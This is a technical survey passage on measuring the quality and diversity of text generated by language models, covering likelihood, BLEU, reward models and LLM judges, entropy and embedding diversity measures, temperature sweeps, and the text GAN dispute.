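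In *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) found that the relation between probability and quality depends on the task. They compared decoding methods on translation, summarisation, dialogue, story writing and text without a prompt. Five people rated each of 200 examples per method on an eight-point scale, except in translation, where the researchers used automatic scores. More probable outputs were generally better in translation and summarisation, but generally worse in story writing and unprompted text.

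The stories show how badly likelihood can fail. These results are for the smaller of two GPT-2 models that the researchers trained further on stories:

| Source of stories | Stories that ended in a repeating loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 95.7% | 1.07 |
| Top-p, $p=0.85$ | 15.9% | 5.5 |
| Top-k, $k=30$ | 2.0% | 7.1 |
| Pure sampling | 0.2% | 30.4 |
| Human writers | 0% | 23.8 |

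The relation between diversity and quality also depended on the task. In translation and summarisation, methods that produced more varied outputs produced worse ones, while in story writing the more varied methods also got better ratings. This is compatible with a trade-off, because text from a generator deep in the likelihood trap is both repetitive and bad, so more randomness can improve both quality and diversity. Translation may also have a trap, but at higher likelihoods than beam search reaches. Wiher and colleagues cite earlier work in which a translation model's most probable output was often an empty string.

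Results on more recent text add little support for using likelihood as a measure of quality. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected human ratings of 100 human stories and 100 stories from five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stories with lower perplexity got slightly better ratings, but the strongest correlation, between perplexity and how well a story achieved its aim, was only −0.23.

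### Overlap with human text

BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, measures what proportion of a text's short word sequences also occur in human reference texts. It usually combines the proportions for sequences of one, two, three, and four words, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. In translation, the references are human translations of the same sentence. Open-ended text has no such references, so evaluators may use a large sample of human writing instead.

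The calculation is fast and needs no language model, but it cannot detect errors that span more than four words. "She opened the door of the house was built in 1920" is ungrammatical, yet every four-word sequence in it is ordinary English. A generator can also get a perfect score by copying a reference text.

BLEU scores can conflict with human ratings even when good references exist. In the summarisation test by Wiher and colleagues, choosing the most probable token at each step got a BLEU score of 16.6 out of 100, and top-k sampling got 11.6. But people rated the top-k summaries higher, at 4.3 on average compared with 3.7.

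### Correct answers

For some tasks, a program can check the output. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run generated code on a set of tests. The quality score is then the proportion of samples that pass. This method takes few resources, is repeatable, and does not depend on anyone's taste.

Checking outputs for correctness measures only part of their quality. Code can pass its tests and still be hard to read, and a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning. A story or a conversation usually has no correct answer, so evaluators of open-ended text use models that approximate human preferences.

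### Reward models and language-model judges

A reward model is trained on human preferences to give a text a numerical score. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that follows written instructions to grade a text or choose between two. Either can score thousands of samples at a small fraction of the cost of human ratings.

How well reward models and general-purpose judges agree with people depends on how the texts differ. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, after removing texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs with large differences in length. In each pair, at least two of three trained annotators had preferred the same text. Four standard reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy and 14 general-purpose judges averaged 53.9%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. Reward models can reach 95% on a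 benchmark that mostly tests safety, facts and following instructions.

The best model scored much higher, reaching 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. It is a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it decides. Two others of the same kind reached only 56.8% and 62.5% in English, so written reasoning alone does not explain the high score. *LitBench* (2025), another test of creative writing, found that reasoning made trained reward models less accurate. The averages for standard reward models may be unreliable, because two of the four models have almost identical English results in every genre, possibly due to a copying error.

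Agreement is higher in other tests. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% for a judge trained for creative writing and 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Pairs that differ in obvious ways are easier to judge, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the pairs.

Comparisons along a frontier are often difficult because neighbouring settings produce texts of similar quality. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests. Scores from reward models, judges and perplexity all correlated less well with the average human rating when responses were similar in quality or when raters disagreed. Part of that drop is statistical, because random variation makes up more of the difference between responses when their human scores are similar. Even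 ratings from a second group of people would then correlate less well with those from the first.

Judges can also score texts so close to the top of the scale that the scores can't separate models. Tutone and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, to grade the same 200 stories from 1 to 5. People gave human and AI stories similar creativity scores, averaging 3.16 and 3.27. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5, so its creativity scores could not rank the five AI models. Among the human stories, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The human ratings were noisy, with only about two per story, so the true agreement may be higher. A newer judge might also do better.

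Some evidence suggests that judges can come close to human reliability on narrower tasks. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B, a more recent open model, on a psychological test in which people think of unusual uses for everyday objects. The model's originality scores had a rank correlation of 0.635 with the average scores of two trained raters, whose own scores correlated with each other at 0.669. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), human raters' scores correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.39 across three tasks, and a judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. Such comparisons slightly favour the judge, because it is compared with an average of several raters, which is less noisy than the single rater each human is compared with.

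### Biases that can change a curve

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour longer answers and answers in a particular position, whatever their content. Some also favour text from their own model family. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists 12 types of bias and warns that a model trained to score well with a judge may learn to exploit the judge's biases. Evaluators can reduce position and length biases by running each comparison in both orders and keeping the texts the same length.

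Using a judge from another developer does not necessarily solve the third problem. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), judges from Alibaba and DeepSeek compared AI-written literature reviews. The judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every criterion, including criteria on which they often disagreed with experts. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

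A bias matters most for a frontier when it changes with the decoding settings. If a judge adds half a point to every text, the whole curve moves up without changing shape. But a judge that overrates smooth, predictable prose may add half a point at low temperatures and nothing at high ones, which exaggerates how much quality falls as diversity rises. Evaluators who use a judge should therefore check it against human ratings at both ends of the curve, as well as at the default setting.

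### Why every average rewards repetition

Even a perfect judge would leave one problem unsolved. The proof by Franca and Tong that repeating one text gives the best generative perplexity also works for any other score of single texts. If $s(x)$ is the score, with higher values better, and $x^*$ is a text with the highest possible score, then for every generator $Q$,

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,s(x)\;\le\;\sum_x Q(x)\,s(x^*)\;=\;s(x^*)$$

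A generator that always outputs $x^*$ reaches this limit, and a varied generator can at best match it. This holds for human ratings, reward models, judges, BLEU and correctness.

Partial repetition also improves the score, as it does with generative perplexity. In the five-output example, suppose raters give 4.5 points to A, 4.2 to each of B, C and D, and 1 to the nonsense text X. The wide generator then averages 3.97, the human writers 4.29 and the narrow generator 4.47. A generator that writes only A gets the highest possible average, 4.5.

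Using many prompts does not remove the problem. The best possible generator then gives the same answer every time it sees a given prompt. Win rates against a fixed opponent have the same weakness, because each text's probability of winning is itself a score for that text. Scoring only the best of ten samples can reward variety in a generator that does not reliably find the best answer, but ten copies of $x^*$ would still get the highest score.

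The proof no longer applies if raters see several outputs together and score the set, because they can notice that the outputs are the same. Such a score combines quality and diversity, so it cannot serve as the quality axis of a frontier.

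## Choosing a measure of diversity

A generator can get the best possible average quality by repeating one text, so a frontier needs a second axis for diversity. Some diversity measures depend on how varied the tokens are within each text, and others on how much the texts differ from one another. A generator can score well on one kind and badly on the other. The four toy generators below write four-letter texts using only a, b, c and d.

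| Generator | Unigram entropy | Position-wise entropy | Joint entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: always writes "abcd" | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Stutter: picks one letter at random and writes it four times | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Echo: picks two letters at random and writes the pair twice | 0.52 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| Free: picks all four letters at random | 0.92 | 1.39 | 5.55 |

Joint entropy is in nats per text, and the other two are in nats per token.

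### Unigram entropy

Unigram entropy measures variety inside a text. If $\hat p_x(v)$ is the share of text $x$ that consists of token $v$, then

$$H_{\text{uni}}=\sum_x Q(x)\Big[-\sum_v \hat p_x(v)\ln \hat p_x(v)\Big]$$

An evaluator computes the bracket for each sampled text and averages the results. A low average is a reliable sign that the texts repeat in loops, like those of Stutter. But the calculation never compares two texts, so Fixed gets the highest value in the table even though it can write only one text.

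Unigram entropy is nevertheless the usual diversity axis for diffusion models. Pynadath and colleagues use it on the assumption that it ranks generators in the same order as joint entropy, the entropy of the distribution over whole texts. They argue that it approximates the average entropy of the tokens at each position, which sets an upper limit on joint entropy. This reasoning works for the entropy of all tokens pooled across texts, but not for unigram entropy, which is computed on each text separately and then averaged. Stutter, for example, has zero unigram entropy but nonzero joint entropy. Franca and Tong prove that pooled entropy is at least as high as both unigram and position-wise entropy, but that neither of those two is an upper limit on the other.

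### Joint entropy

Joint entropy, $H(Q)$, is the quantity that a diversity axis should ideally show, because it covers variety both inside texts and across them. For a left-to-right model it is easy to estimate. The software already computes the probability of every token it draws, so an evaluator can sample $N$ texts and average their surprise:

$$H(Q)\approx-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln Q(x_i)$$

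The probabilities must be the ones used for sampling, after temperature and truncation. If the wide generator from the five-output example runs at a temperature close to zero, it writes only A, and its joint entropy is zero. An evaluator who used the probabilities from temperature 1, where A has probability 0.30, would get 1.20 nats instead.

This method does not work for most diffusion models, because their exact probabilities are unavailable. Masked models that fill blanks by a fixed rule may be an exception, since the exact scoring method by Turok and colleagues should also work on a model's own samples.

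Counting how often each text occurs cannot replace the missing probabilities. With 1,024 samples, an entropy estimate from counts is at most 6.9 nats, whereas the true entropy is probably in the thousands. A left-to-right model with a held-out perplexity of 17.54 has an average surprise of about 2,900 nats on a human text of 1,024 tokens, and its own samples may be about as unpredictable. Collecting more samples hardly helps. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{4800}$ texts of this length, and Franca and Tong cite proofs that, without assumptions about the texts' structure, the number of samples needed grows almost as fast as the number of possible texts.

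### Position-wise entropy and total correlation

Position-wise entropy is easier to estimate because it considers one position at a time. Let $q_t(v)$ be the probability that token $v$ appears at position $t$. For texts of $n$ tokens,

$$H_{\text{pos}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}H(q_t)$$

To estimate this measure, an evaluator lines up the samples and computes the entropy of the tokens at each position. A generator that always writes the same text scores zero, so the measure detects the failure that unigram entropy misses.

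Its relation to joint entropy follows from comparing $Q$ with a generator that draws every position independently from the same $q_t$. The KL divergence between the two is called total correlation:

$$\mathrm{TC}=\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{\prod_t q_t(x_t)}=-H(Q)-\sum_{t}\sum_x Q(x)\ln q_t(x_t)$$

In the last term, each logarithm depends only on the token at position $t$. Adding up $Q(x)$ over all texts with token $v$ at that position gives $q_t(v)$, so the inner sum is $-H(q_t)$. Rearranging gives

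$$H(Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}H(q_t)-\mathrm{TC}$$

Total correlation is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative, and joint entropy is at most $nH_{\text{pos}}$. Subtracting the total correlation from this limit would give the exact joint entropy, but computing the total correlation requires the same unknown probabilities as computing $H(Q)$. The difference can be large. Stutter, Echo and Free have identical position-wise entropy, but their total correlations are 4.16, 2.77 and 0 nats. Ordinary prose also has high total correlation, because grammar and topic make each word depend on the others.

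For this reason, subtracting position-wise entropy from the logarithm of generative perplexity does not isolate the divergence from the scorer. Franca and Tong show that the result is the divergence minus the total correlation, all divided by $n$. A generator could therefore improve the adjusted score by copying the first half of each text into the second. Franca and Tong recommend reporting both unigram and position-wise entropy, which detects Fixed and Stutter but can still miss less obvious repetition.

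### Repeated phrases

Both entropies ignore word order. Distinct-n takes some account of it by counting n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens:

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of }n\text{-grams}}$$

Ippolito and colleagues divide by the number of tokens instead, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Either way, the count usually pools all the samples, so it cannot separate repetition within texts from repetition across them. For example, ten texts from Fixed have a distinct-2 of 3/30, and ten from Stutter have at most 4/30.

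Distinct-n also does not measure differences in meaning. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, show two sets of five replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. The replies in one set disagree, ranging from "Pretty much everything" to "Nothing, really". The other set gives the same answer in five ways, including "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". With punctuation ignored, distinct-2 is 1.00 for the first set and 0.93 for the second, a small difference given how much more the first set varies in meaning.

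Self-BLEU compares the samples in pairs. It applies BLEU, the overlap score from the previous section, with one generated text as the output and another as the reference:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\text{BLEU}(x_i,x_j)$$

Lower Self-BLEU means more diversity. "The cat sat on the mat" and "the cat sat on the rug" share 5 of 6 words, 4 of 5 two-word sequences, 3 of 4 three-word sequences and 2 of 3 four-word sequences. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these proportions, which is 0.76. If the second text is instead the first with its words in reverse order, no two-word sequence matches and the score drops to zero, even though the texts contain the same words. A paraphrase in new words also scores zero. Self-BLEU also does not detect repetition within texts if each text repeats something different.

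Self-BLEU can reveal repetition across samples that unigram entropy does not detect. In tests by Franca and Tong, a diffusion model called CoBit-M had a unigram entropy of 5.39, close to the 5.48 of human text. Its Self-BLEU was 0.545, compared with 0.050 for human text and 0.047 for a left-to-right model, so its samples shared far more phrases with one another than either of those did. Running the model for more steps made its samples more alike while improving their generative perplexity.

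### Similarity of meaning

Embedding measures are meant to compare the content of texts instead of their wording. An encoder turns each text into a vector, called an embedding, and the similarity of two texts is usually the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The simplest measure averages the distance over all pairs, but this average differs little between sets that are already varied. If a set contains $k$ equally sized groups of texts and the groups share no content, the average distance is $1-1/k$. Doubling the number of groups from 2 to 4 raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but doubling from 20 to 40 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.975.

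The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, doubles in both cases. It adapts a measure from ecology, where researchers take the exponential of the entropy of species shares to get an effective number of species. For $N$ texts, the evaluator fills an $N\times N$ table $K$ with pairwise similarities, with 1 for each text compared with itself, and computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/N$. These are non-negative and add up to one, so they can play the part of species shares:

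$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

Two texts with similarity $s$ have eigenvalues $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. They count as 2 texts if $s=0$, as 1.75 if $s=0.5$, as 1.22 if $s=0.9$ and as 1 if they are identical. Ninety copies of one text and 10 copies of a completely different one score 1.38.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds an order $q$ that controls how much rare texts count. For the same hundred samples, the score is 1.60 at $q=0.5$ and 1.11 at $q=\infty$, where it depends only on the largest eigenvalue. The paper recommends a small $q$ for measuring diversity and $q=\infty$ for detecting duplicates.

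The Vendi Score depends on the similarity function. It misses any difference between texts that the encoder does not capture, and it counts two nonsensical texts as diverse if the encoder places them far apart.

When all the samples answer the same prompt, an evaluator can instead group answers that mean the same and count the groups. This would give five for the replies that disagree and one for the replies that all say "not much". If group $g$ has probability $p_g$, the expected count in $N$ samples is

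$$\sum_g\big[1-(1-p_g)^N\big]$$

In the five-output example, this count is 3.6 groups in 10 samples and 4.6 in 100 for the human writers, and 1.7 and 2.0 for the narrow generator. It is easy to interpret and suits the brainstorming and question-answering tasks on which researchers often test chat models. However, someone has to decide when two answers mean the same thing, and nonsense counts as a new answer unless the evaluator removes it. Long texts are also hard to group, because almost every one differs from the rest in some way.

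### How researchers have tested the measures

To test a diversity measure, researchers need texts whose diversity they already know. Tevet and Berant created such texts for three tasks: writing story endings, replying to online comments and continuing three-word prompts. In one test, a model wrote sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. In the other, crowdworkers wrote five responses with content as different as possible, then chose one and rephrased it five times. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the three tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure follows the temperature or the difference in content perfectly.

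| Measure | Temperature | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.57 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| Human ratings of diversity | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.85 |

Distinct-n followed temperature best and content worst. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mainly changes the wording of responses. The evidence is indirect, since human ratings also followed temperature fairly well and are noisier than counts. Even so, a frontier that uses distinct-n and varies the temperature may show a large gain in diversity when much of the change is in phrasing.

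Human ratings of diversity are also imperfect. In pilot tests, people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of bad responses, so the researchers asked raters to judge quality separately and then ignore it when rating diversity.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested whether diversity measures score bad text as varied. Models wrote sets of four sentences from a few given words, such as "walk", "dog" and "park". The researchers then changed the sentences in ways that should lower diversity or quality. These are average scores for sentences by GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Higher scores mean more diversity, and the researchers subtracted Self-BLEU from 100 to match.

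| Set of four sentences | 100 minus Self-BLEU | Distinct-4 (%) | Average embedding distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.5 | 93.0 | 26.8 |
| Three of the four are paraphrases of each other | 63.3 | 89.9 | 17.5 |
| Words of each sentence in random order | 96.8 | 99.9 | 27.6 |
| Grammatical nonsense | 81.0 | 90.3 | 42.0 |

The diversity score based on Self-BLEU, distinct-4 and embedding distance all fell when paraphrases replaced different sentences. Shuffling the words greatly increased the Self-BLEU score and brought distinct-4 close to its maximum, but hardly changed the embedding distance. Nonsense sentences caused a large rise only in embedding distance. Measuring diversity with embeddings therefore avoids rewarding scrambled text, but still rewards fluent text that makes no sense. The published Vendi Scores for the nonsense sentences contain an error, because the average for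 order 0.5 is lower than for order 1, which is mathematically impossible.

The researchers also used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to judge which of two sets was more diverse. When both sets contained good sentences by GPT-4-turbo, Self-BLEU matched GPT-4o's judgment 73.5% of the time and the Vendi Score on embeddings matched it 80.2% of the time. When both contained bad sentences, Self-BLEU matched GPT-4o's judgment only 27.6% of the time, far below chance, while the Vendi Score matched it 81.1% of the time. Five trained annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 80.6% of a sample of pairs, but that sample contained only good sentences, so nobody checked the judgments behind the results for bad sentences.

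Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, the newest and largest such test. They divide diversity into variety (how many categories the texts cover), balance (how evenly the texts are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are). They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in which one of these changes in five steps while the others stay fixed, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly.

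No measure was reliable on all three. Graph Entropy, which measures the structure of a network built from the embeddings, had the highest average correlation, at 0.88. The Vendi Score averaged 0.77. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did much worse, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. In the test with sets of four sentences, it had done only slightly worse than the Vendi Score, possibly because sets that small rarely reach the range where it stops responding.

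The results also depend on the encoder. Average distance followed balance well with one encoder but not with another, and it followed variety poorly with both. Measures that used an encoder trained to represent style could not detect differences in topic. An evaluator should therefore test the chosen measure and encoder together, for example on sets with a known number of topics, before using them to build a frontier.

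### Text length and sample count

Most of these measures change with the amount of text, even when the generator stays the same. Unigram entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the text's length, which is 4.85 nats for 128 tokens and 6.93 for 1,024. Franca and Tong report a unigram entropy of 4.33 nats for human news sentences cut to 128 tokens and 5.48 for web pages of up to 1,024.

Published figures differ even for a single corpus. Pynadath and colleagues found that most human texts in OpenWebText fall between 5.2 and 5.7 nats, with a median of 5.47, whereas *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* cites a range of 5.60 to 5.70. So it is safer to measure the human texts with the same software and length limit as the generated ones.

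Distinct-n falls as text accumulates, because common phrases recur while the total keeps growing. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) adds up distinct-1 to distinct-4 for news articles and gets 2.64 for whole articles but 3.04 for their first three sentences, although the writers are the same. In a large sample, distinct-n can stop separating models. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* reports distinct-1 for 256 long texts from each of five models, and four of the models score 0.10. If each text has 1,024 tokens and the vocabulary has 50,257, no model could score above 0.19. The same models range from 0.53 to 0.61 on distinct-2.

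*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found only a low correlation between Self-BLEU and length. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the Self-BLEU scores in its news test were below 0.01 and had little room to vary. The paper also tries cutting every text to the length of the shortest. This makes scores comparable, but adding a model with shorter outputs means recalculating every other model's score.

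Entropy estimates from few samples tend to be too low, and with 1,024 samples the estimate at any one position cannot exceed 6.9 nats. Sample count has a similar effect on measures that compare texts. The Vendi Score cannot exceed the number of samples, and it often keeps rising as evaluators add more. Ospanov and Farnia (2024) tested this in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, using images with 768-dimensional embeddings. With cosine similarity, the score had almost settled by 5,000 samples. With a Gaussian similarity function, which is not limited to a fixed number of dimensions, it was still rising at 20,000, about the largest sample for which researchers usually compute the score. The version with $q=2$ came close to its final value with fewer than 10,000 samples under both functions, and Ospanov and Farnia prove that it converges for any similarity function.

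Every point on a frontier should use the same number of samples and the same text length. Length needs particular attention when the decoding settings change, because these settings affect how soon a generator produces its end marker. Otherwise, lowering the temperature could appear to change diversity when it has only changed the length of the texts.

### Variety that people also show

A generator that draws every token at random from the whole vocabulary has the highest possible joint entropy. Its distinct-n is close to 1 for longer n-grams, its Self-BLEU is close to zero, and its unigram entropy for 1,024 tokens is about 6.9 nats, well above the human level. To a lesser degree, real models can also score as more diverse while producing worse text. Among the dialogue systems that Ippolito and colleagues compared, pure sampling had the highest distinct-2, at 0.87, but raters found only 55%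 of its replies fluent. Beam search, whose replies were nearly always fluent, had a distinct-2 of only 0.45.

The human value is therefore a better target than the maximum, but a generator can match it and still write differently from humans. In the five-output example, a generator with the human probabilities in reverse order would have the same entropy as the human writers, but 40% of its output would be nonsense. A quality measure would detect this problem, but it would miss a generator that wrote good texts on a different but equally wide range of subjects. Detecting that difference requires a direct comparison with human text, such as recall, the share of human text that the generator could plausibly produce.

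## Drawing the curve by varying the decoding settings

After choosing a measure for each axis, an evaluator draws the curve by sampling the same model at several decoding settings and plotting one point for each setting. The wide generator from the five-output example gives a small curve. Quality is again the average rating, with 4.5 points for A, 4.2 for each of B, C and D, and 1 for the nonsense text X.

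| Temperature | Quality | Joint entropy, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 4.47 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 4.35 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 4.18 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 3.97 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 3.81 | 1.59 |

At temperature 1, the wide generator scores far below the narrow generator, which has a quality of 4.47 and an entropy of 0.33 nats. At temperature 0.08, the two are almost level on both measures. Someone who compared them only at temperature 1 would conclude that the narrow generator writes better, although a lower temperature gives the wide one nearly the same score.

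### The procedure

The evaluator first chooses the prompts, the text length and the number of samples per setting, and keeps them the same at every point on the curve. Zhang and colleagues used 48 prompts and drew ten samples for each prompt at each setting. They required every text to be exactly 30 tokens long, because the quality of very short texts is hard to judge.

A grid with equal steps in temperature does not give equal steps in diversity. In the table above, going from a temperature of 2 to 1 lowers entropy by only 0.05 nats, while going from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers it by about 0.3. A trial run with a few samples per setting shows where the curve needs more points.

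The evaluator then generates the texts, measures their quality and diversity, and adds confidence intervals. For average ratings, Zhang and colleagues used the bootstrap, which many times draws a new set of the same size from the collected data, at random and with replacement, and recomputes the average. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. Redrawing whole prompts, with all their texts, is safer than redrawing single texts, because texts from the same prompt tend to get similar scores.

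The bootstrap can distort diversity measures that compare texts with one another. Because it draws with replacement, about 37% of the resampled texts are repeats, which raises Self-BLEU and lowers the Vendi Score even though the generator has not changed. An evaluator can avoid this by computing diversity separately for each prompt and resampling the prompts instead of the texts, or by repeating the whole experiment with several random seeds and reporting the spread.

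Finally, the evaluator plots the points and joins them in order of the setting's value. Some papers plot both measures so that lower is better, which puts the best generators in the bottom left corner instead of the top right.

### The text GAN dispute

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2020; first released in 2018) established this method. The paper studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated text from real text. In ordinary likelihood training, a model always predicts the next token from human text, but when generating text it has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. Many researchers blamed this mismatch, called exposure bias, for poor samples, and hoped that GANs would avoid it.

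They often compared text GANs on an artificial task from 2017. A small neural network with random weights, called the oracle, writes the training data. Because the oracle can give the exact probability of any text, researchers scored each generator by how surprising its samples were to the oracle. This is the cross-entropy behind generative perplexity, with a perfect scorer. Caccia and colleagues added an ordinary likelihood-trained model to the published GAN scores:

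| Generator | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Likelihood-trained, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood-trained, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood-trained, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The ordinary model scored worst of all at temperature 1, but lowering the temperature to 0.4 made it score better than every GAN without further training. It scored best at 0.001, where it wrote the same sequence over and over.

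Caccia and colleagues therefore added a second axis, each generator's average negative log-likelihood on unseen text from the oracle, which rises steeply when a generator stops covering that text. They changed the official SeqGAN and LeakGAN code to allow sampling at different temperatures, then varied the temperature for these models and their own. The ordinary model's curve was better than the GANs' curves everywhere. CoT, a method with an objective similar to likelihood, roughly matched it. The second axis somewhat favours the ordinary model, because likelihood training directly minimises negative log-likelihood on the reference text.

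The second experiment used news sentences, and at least its first pair of measures did not have this bias. That pair is BLEU for quality and Self-BLEU for diversity, both computed on sequences of up to five words.

| Source of sentences | BLEU (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Human training text | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 |
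| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood-trained, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

At temperature 0.8, the ordinary model beat LeakGAN on both measures. The other three GANs had more varied output than the ordinary model but much lower BLEU, so comparing them required the full temperature sweep, where the ordinary model had the better trade-off throughout. The scores for all four GANs came from an earlier paper, at one setting each, so this test does not show how much a sweep would have helped them.

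The second pair of measures used two language models. One was trained on human text and scored the samples. The other was trained on the samples and tested on human text, which it predicts badly if the samples are poor or too alike. The ordinary model again did better than all the GANs along the whole curve.

The GAN lost to the ordinary model despite getting more tuning. Caccia and colleagues could hardly reproduce the published GAN results, because models trained with most of the official code collapsed badly. They built their own GAN, called RL-GAN, with improvements from several papers. They tried 300 combinations of training settings for it on each dataset, and one-sixth as many for the ordinary model, which used the same code with the adversarial part switched off.

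The best versions of RL-GAN used the lowest learning rate and a long period of ordinary training first, so adversarial training had probably changed them least. The generator's entropy also fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Lowering the temperature might therefore have produced much of the reported gain in quality. Caccia and colleagues cite two independent studies that used temperature sweeps and also found that GANs did worse, including on film reviews and Wikipedia articles. These results cover only the GANs of the time, so they don't rule out that adversarial training could help.

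### Choosing the range

A temperature sweep could run from zero, where the generator always gives the same output, to values at which the text is random, but most of that range is of little use to an evaluator. At temperature zero, the ordinary news model produced the same sentence about a company's shares every time, and at temperature 2 its grammar broke down.

At the diverse end of the curve, Caccia and colleagues stopped at temperature 1 for the model trained by likelihood. This training heavily penalises omissions, so they expected the model to have at least as much entropy as human text and saw no value in adding more. They then adjusted the temperatures of the other models until their diversity was similar. A generator that has lost variety in training may need a temperature above 1 to reach that level.

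At the other end, they used different stopping rules for different plots. For the pair of measures based on trained language models, they stopped when a model trained on the samples predicted human text no better than a model based only on word frequencies. For the ordinary model, this happened below a temperature of 0.5 and came with severe collapse.

In the other two plots, they lowered the temperature until the ordinary model's advantage was clear. This rule is weaker because it depends on the result. If two curves crossed further along, an evaluator who stopped at the first clear difference would miss the crossing. Setting the limit in advance avoids this problem. The range should also include the diversity of human text and the default setting that users get.

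The quality score of human text is not always a useful target. When Caccia and colleagues chose a temperature of about 0.95 to match the BLEU score of the training text, the samples lacked coherence. The samples were consistently good only at temperatures where BLEU was twice that score.

A sweep should change the temperature only at sampling time. Caccia and colleagues trained 30 GANs that differed only in training temperature. The models adapted to it, and those trained at higher temperatures produced less varied text.

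### Temperature on tokens and on whole texts

Software applies temperature token by token, which can give different results from applying it to whole texts. This table gives the full results, at a temperature of 0.5, for the earlier example by Zhang and colleagues, in which the first token is equally likely to be A or B:

| Text | Original probability | Token-by-token temperature | Whole-text temperature |
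|---|---|---|---|
| First text starting with A | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.034 |
| Second text starting with A | 0.40 | 0.471 | 0.542 |
| First text starting with B | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.212 |
| Second text starting with B | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.212 |

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results. For whole texts, the squares are 0.01, 0.16, 0.0625 and 0.0625, which add up to 0.295. The chance that the text starts with A or B is then

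$$P(A)=\frac{0.01+0.16}{0.295}=0.5763,\qquad P(B)=\frac{0.0625+0.0625}{0.295}=0.4237$$

The software rescales probabilities token by token, starting with A and B, which stay at 0.5 each because they are equal. It changes the balance between the two A texts only at the next step. No choice of temperatures could give 0.5763, even with a different one at each step, because the first step does not take into account that A leads to an unusually likely text.

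Whole-text temperature is optimal in one respect. Suppose quality is the log-probability of a text under the model, $\ln P(x)$, and the evaluator wants the distribution $Q$ with the highest average quality at a given entropy. This amounts to maximising

$$\sum_x Q(x)\ln P(x)+T\,H(Q)$$

where $T$ sets the value of entropy relative to quality. Setting the derivative for each $Q(x)$ to zero, with the condition that the probabilities add up to one, gives

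$$\ln P(x)-T\ln Q(x)=\text{constant},\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q(x)\propto P(x)^{1/T}$$

This is whole-text temperature, so by this measure of quality no other method can produce a better curve from the same model.

Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, because rescaling them requires a sum over all possible texts. Zhang and colleagues avoided the sum with a form of rejection sampling they called selective sampling. It draws a text from the unmodified model and keeps it with a probability proportional to $P(x)^{1/T-1}$. The kept texts occur in proportion to $P(x)\cdot P(x)^{1/T-1}=P(x)^{1/T}$, as required. To avoid the likelihood trap, in which the most probable texts read badly, the method also discards any text whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold.

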